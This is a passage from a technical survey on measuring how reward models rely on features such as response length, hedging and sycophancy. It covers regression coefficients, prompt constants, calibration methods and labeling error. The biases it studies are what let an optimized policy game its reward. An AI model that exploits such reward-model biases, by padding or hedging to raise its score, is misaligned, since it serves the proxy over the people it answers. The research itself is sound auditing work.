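Their definition of reliance has no intercept, which affects the second number. With an intercept, the average-slope result applies, so the coefficient is the average of the slope in the direction of $\phi_1$. That slope is $1 + 2\phi_1$, which averages $1 + 2 \times (-1.5) = -2$. The two coefficients are equal when the mean is 0, but they change sign at different means, about −0.35 without an intercept and −0.5 with one. At a mean of −0.4, the coefficient is about −0.13 without an intercept and +0.2 with one, so two analysts with the same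 data could disagree about whether the reward model favors the feature.

Lamparth and colleagues also examined the effect of subtracting the estimated credit for $\phi_1$ and then optimizing a policy against the corrected reward. The true reward in the simulation depended only on $\phi_3$. Correcting with the coefficient from the audit distribution centered at 0 lowered the true reward by 0.10, while using the coefficient from the distribution centered at −1.5 raised it by 0.14. In 50 simulated runs of 100,000 comparisons each, reward models fitted to the comparisons closely matched these predictions. Without the squared term in the reward, the coefficient is 1 at every mean, so both corrections have the same effect.

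### How reward varies with length in practice

The simulation's designers chose its curve. Zhao and colleagues fitted the curve of a real reward model, which they had trained on 30,000 examples from a public dataset of human preferences.

They used a second network, with only about 6,400 parameters, whose only input is the length of a response. It converts the length into 32 numbers using sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, so it can represent curves of many shapes. Training maximizes the absolute correlation between the small network's output and the reward model's score. This determines the shape of the curve but not its height or scale, because adding a constant to the output or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the correlation.

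The fitted curve rises almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then becomes much flatter and in some cases falls slightly. A coefficient estimated from answers shorter than 100 tokens would therefore greatly overstate the reward gained by going from 200 tokens to 300.

The steep part of the curve may not be purely length bias, because very short answers are often incomplete and completeness is an omitted variable here too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their limitations, where they question whether human preferences are independent of length.

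They then trained the reward model to predict human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the fitted curve, switching every eight steps between updating the two networks. For a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where people had chosen the longer response and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where they had chosen the shorter one. Overall accuracy hardly changed (70.1% to 69.8%). With best-of-8 selection, the win rate adjusted for length rose from 68.3% to 72.6%, and the average length of the selected responses fell from 638 to 543 characters.

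A straight line achieved most of these gains, so they do not show that modeling the curve was necessary. When the researchers replaced the small network with a line and kept the rest of the method, the adjusted win rate was 71.7%. With a polynomial it was 67.1%, which is lower than with no correction. The curve may have had only a small advantage because the selected responses averaged fewer than 150 tokens, so many did not extend far into the flat part. The study gives stronger evidence that the reward is curved than that the curve matters for correcting it.

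### When the effect of one feature depends on another

A reward can be linear in each feature separately and still have coefficients that vary. This happens when features *interact*, meaning the effect of one on the reward depends on the value of another.

Suppose a reward model gives an extra point for hedging if the answer is wrong and nothing for hedging if it is right. If the feature set includes an intercept, an indicator for hedging and an indicator for a wrong answer, and hedging is equally common in right and wrong answers, then the coefficient of hedging equals the share of wrong answers. The coefficient is 0.1 on an easy benchmark where 10% of the answers are wrong and 0.6 on a hard one where 60% are, even though the reward model scores hedging by the same rule on both.

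If hedging is more common in wrong answers than in right ones, the coefficient is no longer a simple average over answers. Groups in which hedging varies more get more weight. For example, if half the answers are wrong, and hedging appears in 50% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, the coefficient is 0.74 instead of 0.5.

Interactions can also make a feature's effects cancel completely. Suppose the reward model adds a point for hedging a wrong answer and subtracts a point for hedging a right one, which many people would consider good behavior. On a benchmark that pairs one right answer with one wrong answer, half the answers are wrong. If right and wrong answers are hedged equally often, the coefficient on hedging is zero, and hedging would appear not to affect the score.

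For normally distributed features, the average-slope result also covers interactions between features. If the reward contains the term $\kappa\phi_1\phi_2$, the coefficient of $\phi_1$ in a regression with an intercept includes $\kappa$ times the mean of $\phi_2$. The credit for length could therefore seem to change between two audit distributions because one contains more hedging, even if the lengths are identical.

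### Ways of dealing with curves and interactions

The most direct remedy is to add the missing terms to the feature set. The peaked reward equals $-9 + 6L - L^2$, so it is exactly linear in a constant, $L$ and $L^2$. A regression on these three features gives the same coefficients, −9, 6 and −1, under every distribution with at least three different lengths. The 6 is now the slope at a length of zero, so it no longer measures the credit for length in general. The useful result is the slope at a given length, $6 - 2L$, which is +4 at 100 tokens and −4 at 500.

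Analysts rarely know that a curve is quadratic, so they can use *splines*, which assume less about its shape. A spline consists of simple pieces that join at chosen points called knots. For a curve like the one Zhao and colleagues found, a regression might need only two features, the length and the number of tokens beyond 100 (zero for shorter answers). The coefficient of the first is the slope below 100 tokens, and the sum of the two coefficients is the slope above 100. More knots let the fit follow more complicated curves, but each extra feature is correlated with the others and makes the individual coefficients less stable. Splines are unreliable at lengths that the audit set does not contain.

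Modeling an interaction requires a product term, such as hedging multiplied by an indicator for wrong answers. Both features have to be measured, and correctness may need human checking. The number of possible products grows quickly with the number of features (ten features have 45 pairs), so in practice analysts have to choose which interactions are plausible enough to include.

Another approach repeats the original regression in different regions of the data. Buja and colleagues propose weighting the observations by a bell curve centered at a chosen value of the feature. They estimate the coefficient with the curve centered at each of nine points across the feature's range and plot the results. If the coefficient is well-specified, the plot is flat. White had earlier proposed a formal test of the same idea, which compares the coefficients under two sets of weights.

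Buja and colleagues applied the method to data on homelessness in 505 census tracts of Los Angeles. In the ordinary regression, the coefficient for the percentage of minority residents was 0.12 with a standard error of about 0.17, so it was not distinguishable from zero. The reweighted estimates were negative where the percentage was low and positive where it was high. An analyst who ran only the ordinary regression could easily have concluded that the variable did not matter.

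The method is better at finding a change of sign than at measuring the slope. If lengths are normally distributed around 300 tokens and the bell has the same standard deviation, the estimates for the peaked reward are exactly half the true slopes, because each one gives much of its weight to responses closer to the middle. A narrower bell would reduce this problem but leave fewer responses for each estimate. Even when the plot is flat, a feature's effect may depend on another feature. For instance, weighting by the amount of hedging may not reveal that the effect of hedging depends on correctness.

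Running the regression on several audit distributions requires no guess about which terms are missing and shows directly how much the coefficient varies, but it does not explain why. To look for the cause, an analyst can reweight one set of responses so that its lengths match those of another, then run the regression again. If the two coefficients then agree, a curved relationship between length and reward is a likely explanation. If they still differ, the sets probably differ in something else that affects the score.

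This comparison is still needed after correcting for a curve. Lamparth and colleagues tested an existing method that adjusts scores with a flexible local fit on length. Among answers to the same prompt, the corrected scores of four recent reward models were negatively correlated with length on general instructions. On school mathematics problems, the correlations were positive for all four and for a fifth model.

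### Choosing the audit distribution

No audit distribution is correct for every purpose, and Lamparth and colleagues ask researchers to state which one they used. The most common choices suit different questions.

| Audit distribution | Question the coefficient answers |
|---|---|
| Benchmark responses | How do the scores vary with the feature on a fixed public test? |
| The reward model's training data | How do the scores vary with the feature on the examples it learned from? |
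| Samples from the reference model | How do the scores vary among the responses that optimization starts from? |
| Responses from actual use | How do the scores vary on the answers that users receive? |

Researchers can use benchmarks to compare reward models on identical responses. But a benchmark's designers choose the mix of right and wrong answers, and often which people or language models write them. As the hedging example shows, that mix can determine the size of a coefficient and even hide the effect completely.

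Training data are useful for investigating where a bias came from, because an analyst can compare the regression coefficients for the reward model's scores with the pattern in the human choices, such as a tendency to choose the longer response. The result may not apply well to newer models' answers if these are much longer or have a different style.

Samples from the reference model are the natural choice for a developer about to use the reward model for best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, because these are the responses the reward model will need to distinguish. They are less useful for rare features. If the reference model hedges in one answer out of a thousand, even a large sample contains few hedged answers. Optimization also changes the responses, so a coefficient measured at the start may not hold for later ones.

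Lamparth and colleagues also list audit distributions tied to a particular group of annotators, either people or language models. The formula for the reliance coefficients uses only the features and the reward model's scores, not the annotators' labels. The choice of group therefore affects the coefficients only if it changes which prompts and responses are in the set, as when the analyst keeps only the responses the annotators preferred.

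## Comparisons across prompts and within one prompt

The regressions so far pool the responses to all prompts and give a *pooled coefficient*, which depends partly on differences in average score between prompts. Training on comparisons does not determine those differences, and they don't affect best-of-N selection or KL-regularized training. A *within-prompt coefficient* avoids them by comparing each response only with other responses to the same prompt.

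### A free constant for every prompt

Adding a constant $b(x)$ to the scores of all responses to prompt $x$ doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probability for any two of them, because the constant cancels. Comparisons within a prompt therefore can't determine $b(x)$. For example, annotators may compare two poems or two proofs, but never a poem with a proof. A trained reward model still gives poems one average score and proofs another, but any other pair of averages would fit the comparisons equally well.

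The constant also has no effect on best-of-N selection, since every candidate receives it. In KL-regularized training, it multiplies every response's weight, exp(score/β), by the same factor $e^{b(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when the weights are rescaled into probabilities that sum to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model, therefore puts rewards that differ only by such a term into one equivalence class. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates the justification, which is that rewards in the same class predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy.

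In practice, prompt constants can still affect training. Many implementations "whiten" the rewards in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the division has the same effect as changing β. A batch contains many prompts, so its standard deviation includes the differences between their average scores. If the standard deviation is 0.5, whitening turns a one-point gap between two responses into a gap of 2. If prompt constants raise the standard deviation to 2, the same gap becomes 0.5. The constants then affect how strongly training acts on the gaps between responses, but not which responses score higher.

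### Two prompts

Suppose one prompt asks for a definition and another for an essay, and that the audit set contains two responses to each.

| Prompt | Length (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 100 | 2 |
| Definition | 200 | 1 |
| Essay | 500 | 6 |
| Essay | 600 | 5 |

For both prompts, the longer response scores one point lower, and the reward model predicts that people would choose the shorter one 73% of the time. The pooled slope nevertheless suggests a strong preference for length. The mean length is 350 tokens and the mean score is 3.5. With length in hundreds of tokens, the products of the length and score deviations sum to 15 and the squared length deviations sum to 17, so the slope is 15/17, or about +0.88 points per 100 tokens.

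Now subtract 4 from both essay scores, so that they become 2 and 1. The predicted preferences are the same as before, but the pooled slope falls to −0.06. In general, adding $c$ to both essay scores gives a pooled slope of $(15 + 4c)/17$, which can be any number at all. The example is extreme because there are only two prompts and their lengths are far apart, but the same thing happens in larger sets. Adding $b(x)$ changes the pooled coefficients by

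$$\left(E[\Phi\Phi^\top]\right)^{-1} E[\Phi\, b(x)],$$

which is zero only if the constants have an average product of zero with every feature.

### The within-prompt coefficient

To remove the constants, Lamparth and colleagues subtract each prompt's average from both the features and the scores:

$$\bar\Phi = \Phi - E[\Phi \mid x], \qquad \bar r = r - E[r \mid x].$$

They then apply the usual formula to these deviations:

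$$g_{\text{within}} = \left(E[\bar\Phi\bar\Phi^\top]\right)^{-1} E[\bar\Phi\,\bar r].$$

Adding $b(x)$ to the scores also raises the prompt's average score by $b(x)$, so $\bar r$ and the coefficient do not change. In the example, the deviations in length are −0.5 and +0.5 for each prompt, and the deviations in score are +0.5 and −0.5, so the within-prompt slope is −1 for any value of $c$.

Giving each prompt its own intercept produces the same coefficients as subtracting each prompt's mean from the scores and features before regressing, by the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. Economists call this a fixed-effects regression. If the audit set has exactly two responses per prompt, as many preference datasets do, regressing the difference in score on the differences in features without an intercept also gives these coefficients.

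The matrix $E[\bar\Phi\bar\Phi^\top]$ has to be invertible, which is a stricter requirement than before. A within-prompt regression cannot estimate a coefficient for a feature that never varies among responses to the same prompt. For example, if every answer is in the language of its prompt, the regression cannot measure how much the reward model favors writing in French. If the audit set has only one response per prompt, the regression cannot estimate any coefficients.

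The pooled averages split exactly into a part from within prompts and a part from between them. With $m = E[\Phi \mid x]$ for a prompt's average features,

$$E[\Phi\Phi^\top] = E[\bar\Phi\bar\Phi^\top] + E[m m^\top],$$

$$E[\Phi r] = E[\bar\Phi\,\bar r] + E\big[m\,E[r \mid x]\big].$$

The cross terms vanish because the deviations average to zero for each prompt. With one feature and an intercept, the pooled slope is a weighted average of the within-prompt slope and the slope through the prompt averages, and the weights are the shares of the feature's variance within and between prompts. In the example, the prompt averages are 1.5 points at 150 tokens and 5.5 points at 550 tokens, so the between-prompt slope is +1. Only 1/17 of the variance in length is within prompts, and

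$$\tfrac{1}{17}(-1) + \tfrac{16}{17}(+1) = \tfrac{15}{17}.$$

With several features, the weights are matrices, and a pooled coefficient can even lie outside the range between its within-prompt and between-prompt counterparts.

Lamparth and colleagues expect a large gap between the pooled and within-prompt coefficients for length, because harder prompts tend to get longer answers. They suggest computing both. If the pooled coefficient is large and the within-prompt one is small, the reliance comes from differences between prompts, which optimization does not act on.

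The within-prompt coefficient is an average over prompts. If a reward model adds a point per 100 tokens for essays and subtracts the same amount for definitions, and lengths vary equally for both, the coefficient is zero. Best-of-N selection would still favor long essays and short definitions.

### Correcting with the wrong slope

A developer who relied on the pooled slope of +0.88 might subtract 0.88 points per 100 tokens from every score. The pooled slope would then be zero, but the within-prompt slope would change from −1 to −1.88. The reward model already favored shorter responses, and this correction would raise its predicted probability that people choose the shorter response from 73% to 87%.

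The correction also depends on the arbitrary constants. When 4 points are subtracted from the essays' rewards, the pooled slope is −0.06, and removing it changes the within-prompt slope only to −0.94. Before correction, the two versions of the reward agree on every comparison within a prompt and have the same optimal policy, but applying the same correction procedure to both removes this agreement.

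Subtracting the within-prompt coefficient avoids this. In the example, this adds one point per 100 tokens, which gives both definitions a score of 3 and both essays a score of 11. Length no longer affects the choice between responses to either prompt. However, the pooled slope rises from +0.88 to +1.88, so an auditor who looked only at that slope would conclude that the correction had made the length bias worse.

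### Post-hoc reward calibration

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses a pooled fit to remove length bias. The method treats each score as the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length. It estimates the bias from scores the reward model has already produced, so it needs no new labels or training.

For each response, the method takes a fixed fraction of the data with the most similar lengths and fits a line to the scores, giving more weight to closer lengths. The line's value at the response's own length is the estimated bias. The method repeats the fit several times, giving less weight to responses far from the fitted curve, and then subtracts the final estimate from each response's score. This local regression can follow almost any smooth curve, and it takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 responses on one processor.

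The main assumption is that length is unrelated to true quality, meaning that two responses to the same prompt have equal true rewards on average, whatever their lengths. The bias must also change slowly with length, and the data must contain enough responses of similar length.

However, the assumption concerns pairs of responses to the same prompt, while the regression pools responses to all prompts. In the two-prompt example, if the bias is −1 point per 100 tokens, removing it leaves equal scores within each prompt, 3 and 3 or 11 and 11, so the assumption holds exactly. But the average score in the pool rises with length, because the essays have both longer answers and a higher constant. Even with thousands of prompts like these, the local regression would fit a rising curve and subtract a bias of the wrong sign. A pooled fit needs the further assumption that prompts with longer answers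 do not have systematically higher or lower calibrated rewards.

Huang and colleagues still report that the local regression raised the scores of 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, by an average of 2.93 points, or 3.11 when they applied a simple length penalty first. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. Five models got worse under the local regression, but none by much more than a point.

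Part of the gain may come from the benchmark itself, since always choosing the shorter response gets 60% of RewardBench right. The average gain was largest, at 3.14 points, when the estimated bias was multiplied by 1.4 before being subtracted, which overcorrects for length.

Their training experiments are stronger evidence. For each of about 60,000 instructions, they scored five responses and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a training pair. In all four combinations of two language models and two reward models, calibrated scores raised the length-controlled win rate (based on a judge's preferences, adjusted for response length) by 7 to 10 points over the original scores. A plain penalty of 0.001 points per character achieved most of this improvement, but the win rate with calibration was 1.4 to 4.2 points higher.

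Each of these training pairs contains two responses to the same prompt, so a pooled correction can help within prompts too. Both reward models strongly favored longer responses in separate tests. When the within-prompt slope is large and positive, subtracting a positive pooled slope can help even if the two slopes differ.

### Testing two corrections with best-of-N selection

Lamparth and colleagues tested the calibration on five reward models, four recent ones and an older one based on DeBERTa. A small Llama model wrote 64 candidate responses to each prompt. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fitted the corrections on some prompts and tested them on other prompts, 512 from AlpacaEval and 807 from GSM8K.

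One study compared calibration with probe removal, which deletes a direction for length from the reward model's activations. For each prompt, the researchers computed the correlation between score and length among the 64 candidates, then averaged the correlations over prompts. A judge also compared the responses selected with the corrected scores against those selected with the original scores. If the responses selected with the corrected scores have a length-controlled win rate above 50%, the correction improved the selection.

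Averaged over the five reward models, the absolute pooled correlation on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037 after calibration, while the absolute within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Probe removal reduced the within-prompt correlation to 0.035.

| AlpacaEval | Correlation: original | Calibration | Probe removal | Win rate: calibration | Probe removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
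| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The increase from 0.103 to 0.116 is small. More importantly, removing almost all of the pooled correlation did not, on average, reduce the within-prompt correlation. Three reward models went from favoring longer candidates to favoring shorter ones, as one would expect if the pooled slope was larger than the within-prompt slope. But calibration worked well on DeBERTa, which had the strongest preference for length. This is consistent with the gains Huang and colleagues found with strongly biased reward models.

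On GSM8K, the error went in the opposite direction.

| GSM8K | Correlation: original | Calibration | Probe removal | Accuracy: original | Calibration | Probe removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.297 | +0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.030 | +0.146 | +0.001 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.022 | +0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
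| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | +0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | +0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Within a problem, length had almost no correlation with the four recent models' scores before calibration. After calibration, all four tended to score longer solutions higher. The pooled curve of score against length probably sloped downward for these models, because hard problems need longer solutions and also produce more wrong answers, which get low scores. Subtracting such a curve would raise the scores of longer solutions relative to shorter ones.

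The selection results are less clear than the correlations. On AlpacaEval, calibration produced two win rates significantly below 50%, two slightly but significantly above it, and one indistinguishable from it. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the most distorted correlation after calibration, at −0.228, yet it had calibration's best win rate. Probe removal moved AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation almost to zero, but its win rate was the lowest in the table. A within-prompt correlation measures how length and score are related among the candidates, and bringing it closer to zero does not guarantee that the model will choose a better one.

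Average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.1% to 61.2% with calibration and rose to 62.8% with probe removal. Almost all of the rise came from DeBERTa, while the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points.

The comparison favored probe removal in one respect, because the researchers fitted the probe on long and short responses to the same prompt, whereas calibration used a pooled curve. They did not test a local regression on within-prompt deviations, so the experiment cannot show whether working on activations is better than adjusting scores. They also used the calibration method's default settings, as in the original experiments, instead of tuning it for each reward model. Lamparth and Fein co-authored both the probe method and this comparison, which Fein and colleagues also report.

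### What best-of-N selection can show

Best-of-N selection is a good test of a correction because it compares responses to the same prompt, as reinforcement learning does. It also takes little compute, since it involves no training, and it shows which responses a developer would get by using the corrected scores.

An evaluation that always picks the top-scoring candidate cannot detect a change in the size of the gaps between scores. If a correction halved every gap, the same candidates would win, but KL-regularized training would behave as if β had doubled. Lamparth and colleagues note that one could instead sample a candidate with probability proportional to exp(score/β). As the number of candidates grows, this approaches the optimal KL-regularized policy. Always picking the top candidate corresponds to a β close to zero.

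The candidates also limit the test, since reinforcement learning might eventually produce a high-scoring kind of padding that the small Llama model never wrote in 64 attempts. Another language model's candidates could give different results. The experiment measured only length, so it could have missed a correction making the selected responses more confident or more heavily formatted. Lamparth and colleagues also prove a more general limit on what audits can certify, which matters most after a model has been optimized.

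### When the pooled coefficient is the right one

Some uses of a reward model compare scores across prompts. A developer might filter a training set by keeping every response that scores above 3. In the two-prompt example, this keeps both essays and neither definition, so the filtered set has longer responses than the original, even though the reward model penalizes length for both prompts. This result is predictable from the pooled slope of +0.88 but not from the within-prompt slope of −1. The same applies to a system that sends every answer below a fixed score to a human reviewer.

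The constants also affect such a filter. With another reward model that fitted the comparisons equally well, the filter could keep the definitions and discard the essays. The pooled coefficient accurately describes what this filter does, but a developer who wants the best responses to each prompt should rank them within the prompt. Training on absolute ratings fixes the constants, because the loss then depends on each score as well as on the differences between scores.

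The pooled and within-prompt coefficients can also be close, and then it matters little which one is used. This is more likely when most of the variation in length is within prompts. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues fitted the calibration curve to responses from 184 language models to the same 805 instructions. Different models often answer the same instruction at very different lengths, so this pooled curve probably reflects within-prompt differences much more than a curve fitted to a single model's responses would.

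## Measuring the features, choosing units and estimating error

In the examples so far, the feature values were given. An analyst usually has to score thousands of responses for features such as hedging. Mistakes in those scores change the coefficients, including the coefficient of length, and adding more responses does not remove the error.

### Ways of scoring hedging

The simplest method is to count phrases from a list. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, count "caution markers" per 100 words, using a list that includes "may be", "important to", "lead to" and "such as". Anyone can repeat the count and get the same result. But "such as" usually introduces an example, and "lead to" often states a consequence confidently, so ordinary explanation also raises the score. Because the score is a rate, one hedge adds 2 to the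 score of a 50-word answer but only 0.25 to the score of a 400-word answer. A linear coefficient on the rate therefore gives the hedge in the short answer eight times the effect on predicted reward.

Word lists also ignore context, such as whether "not" comes before "certain". *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) compares keyword scores with a language model's classification of the same speakers' sentences. The keyword scores made every speaker seem to express more certainty when being more negative. This link was not significant for any speaker with the language model's labels, and for two speakers negativity was correlated with hedging instead (0.88 and 0.72). The p-values suggest only about a dozen months of data for each of those speakers, but the two methods clearly give different results.

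A second option is to train a classifier on labeled examples. For hedges in human dialogue, *How About Kind of Generating Hedges using End-to-End Neural Models?* (2023) cites an F1 score of 96.7 for the best trained classifier and 94.7 for hand-written rules. F1 combines the share of flagged hedges that are real with the share of real hedges that are flagged. The researchers chose the rules anyway, because a trained classifier may be biased toward the categories most common in its training data. Either method could do worse on chatbot answers, which differ from the dialogues.

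The third option is to give a language model a definition and have it rate each response. For *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025), two researchers rated 40 responses from each of seven models and used these ratings to write a prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model's ratings then agreed with theirs more than 90% of the time, but agreement may be lower on new responses because they had used the same ratings to write the prompt. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes a broader check that compares the language model's scores with people's ratings of whole texts and with how people interpret individual hedge words.

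Such checks should use individual responses, because the regression does. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human and language-model ratings of single responses correlated at 0.60 for guardedness and 0.14 for deference. Averaging the ratings for each of the 25 models raised the guardedness correlation to 0.78, but this higher figure is weak evidence of how well the ratings distinguish one response from another.

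You can also combine a list with ratings, so that a strong hedge counts for more than a weak one. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) used three small language models to rate how confident each hedging phrase sounds, from 0 to 100, with up to 180 ratings per phrase.

### What random error does

The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between responses. In the running example, the true coefficients are 0.6 for length and −0.2 for hedging. Suppose the analyst measures hedging with a reliability of 0.6. The measured score is $W = H + u$, where the error $u$ is unrelated to length, true hedging and the reward. True hedging has variance 1, so $W$ has variance $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$. The error does not change any covariance with length or reward, and the equations for the best weights become

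$$g_L + 0.5\,g_W = 0.5$$

$$0.5\,g_L + 1.67\,g_W = 0.1$$

The solution is $g_W \approx -0.11$ and $g_L \approx 0.55$. The estimated penalty for hedging is only about half its true size.

Partialling out length leaves true hedging with variance 0.75 and the error with its full variance of 0.67, so true hedging makes up 0.75/1.42, or 53%, of the remaining variance. The coefficient therefore shrinks to 53% of −0.2. This is more shrinkage than the reliability of 60% would suggest, because length predicts part of true hedging but none of the error.

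Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation bias. The error in measuring hedging also biases the length coefficient, even though length was counted exactly. Because the regression can only partly adjust for hedging, the length coefficient moves from 0.6 toward 0.5, its value when hedging is left out of the feature set. If length had no true effect, it would still get a coefficient of about −0.05 here. The coefficients of features that are easy to count therefore tend to include part of the effect of correlated features that are hard to measure.

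Averaging two scores with independent errors would raise the reliability to 0.75 and move the hedging estimate to −0.14. An analyst who knows the error variance can also subtract it from the 1.67 in the second equation, which recovers −0.2 exactly. Analysts usually estimate that variance by scoring the same responses twice. Two runs of the same language model are a poor choice because they can repeat the same mistakes and make the scores look more reliable than they are.

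### When errors follow a pattern

An error that adds the same amount to every score does not bias the slope in a regression with an intercept. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) illustrates this with simulated data, in which the slope stays essentially the same.

Errors that depend on another feature do change the coefficients. Suppose the word list finds more false hedges in longer answers, so that $W = H + 0.5L$. The reward $0.6L - 0.2H$ then equals $0.7L - 0.2W$. The estimated coefficient on hedging is still $-0.2$, but the one on length is 0.7 instead of 0.6.

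Errors related to the reward can be worse, even when they are rare. Suppose that 5% of responses hedge and another 5% are refusals. Refusals score −2 and all other responses score 0. A language model labels every hedge correctly but also labels the refusals as hedges, so 95% of its labels are right. The responses labeled as hedges average −1, because half of them are refusals, and all other responses average 0. The regression coefficient for hedging is therefore −1. With correct labels, it would be about +0.11, because the refusals would lower the average for unhedged responses.

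*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns about 95% accuracy for this reason, and *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns about accuracies above 90%. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), different language models make different errors, so replacing one with another can change both the size and the direction of the bias. Rerunning the regression with a second model's labels is an easy way to check for this problem, although it can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

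A better remedy is to have people label a random sample of the responses. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes two methods that rely on such a sample, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. Both use the human labels to estimate how far the machine labels shift the result, and then correct the estimate computed from the full set.

### Two labels for sycophancy

Lamparth and colleagues regressed response length on each of two plausible labels for sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, and found that the labels had quite different relationships with length. Because the outcome was length rather than reward, their coefficients measure how much sycophancy and length overlap. That overlap determines how much one feature's reliance coefficient changes when the other feature is left out.

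The data were 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For every post, Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. A language-model judge assigned the first label, which records whether the response endorses what the poster did. The second label comes from a separate question, in which the model had to give a verdict. A verdict that the poster was not at fault counts as sycophantic.

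| Difference in characters (95% interval) | Endorsement label | Verdict label |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for the language model | −73.3 (−88.0 to −58.6) | +9.3 (−5.7 to 24.2) |
| Adjusting for the language model and the post | −124.5 (−140.0 to −108.9) | −15.0 (−30.3 to 0.3) |
| Same adjustments, both labels in one regression | −128.7 (−144.8 to −112.6) | +16.7 (1.0 to 32.5) |

Endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter after adjusting for the model and the post. The verdict label showed no reliable link to length, and its estimate changed sign depending on the controls. The two labels, neither of which is a human annotation, agreed on 72.1% of responses, compared with about 51% expected by chance. The endorsement label suits this purpose better because it describes the text whose length was counted, while the verdict comes from another query.

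The change from −73.3 to −124.5 probably comes mostly from adjusting for the post. If some posts drew both longer answers and more endorsement, comparing across posts would hide part of the difference between answers to the same post. The adjustment is incomplete because it uses *random intercepts*, which pull each post's estimated average toward the overall average, so a full within-prompt regression might give an even larger difference.

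The difference in characters does not show how strongly the two features are correlated, because the correlation also depends on how much lengths vary. Ignoring the controls, the same difference would correspond to a correlation of about −0.12 if the standard deviation of length were 500 characters, and about −0.24 if it were 250.

### Points or standard deviations

A raw coefficient gives points of reward per unit of the feature. A *standardized coefficient* gives standard deviations of reward per standard deviation of the feature:

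$$g_{\text{std}} = g_{\text{raw}} \times \frac{\mathrm{sd}(\text{feature})}{\mathrm{sd}(\text{reward})}.$$

Standardizing makes it possible to compare features with different units, such as tokens and hedge words, but it also makes the result depend on how much the feature varies in the audit set. Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 points per 100 tokens, and the rest of its score has variance 1 and is unrelated to length. If lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the standardized coefficient is 0.20. If the standard deviation is 200 tokens, the coefficient is 0.62, although the reward model still adds the same amount per token.

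| | Every score doubles | Length varies more | Score varies more for unrelated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient of length | Doubles | Same, if the reward is linear | Same |
| Standardized coefficient | Same | Usually larger | Smaller |
| Ratio of two raw coefficients | Same | Same, if the reward is linear | Same |

Standardized coefficients can be misleading for rare features. If a hedge lowers the reward by 2 points but occurs in only 1% of responses, and the reward has a standard deviation of 2, the standardized coefficient is about −0.10. This accurately describes how little hedging contributes to the variation in reward, but a developer may care more about the 2-point drop for each hedged answer. For a feature that is either present or absent, the raw coefficient is usually easier to interpret.

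### Comparing reward models

Two reward models can rank responses almost identically but score them on very different scales. Once a reward model ranks most of its training pairs correctly, widening all the score gaps still lowers the loss, so the final scale depends on how long training lasts, how noisy the labels are and how strongly training limits large scores.

In an extreme example from *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, the original reward model scored sound advice an average of 37.06 points higher than harmful advice across 799 pairs. After training on only 1,000 pairs that favored politeness, the average gap was 2.98 points. Both versions usually preferred the sound answer, but their raw coefficients would be hard to compare.

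The change of scale also affects how to interpret the rise in the hedging correlation from 0.07 to 0.26. These rank correlations relate the difference in score to the difference in hedge words within each pair, so prompt constants cancel. The standard deviation of the score differences fell from 13.31 to 2.26 after training. If these were ordinary correlations, one standard deviation more hedging would go with a score about 0.9 points higher before training and 0.6 points higher after it. Hedging would then explain a larger share of the score differences after training but add fewer points. With β unchanged, this source would push a policy trained against the new version slightly less toward hedging.

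Comparisons between reward models are most informative when they use the same responses, the same feature set and the same treatment of prompt averages. The signs of the coefficients are then comparable across models, and so are the ratios between coefficients within each model. For example, if a hedge lowers the reward by 0.2 points and 100 extra tokens raise it by 0.4, one hedge cancels the effect of 50 extra tokens, regardless of the model's reward scale. Ratios become unstable when the coefficient in the denominator is close to zero.

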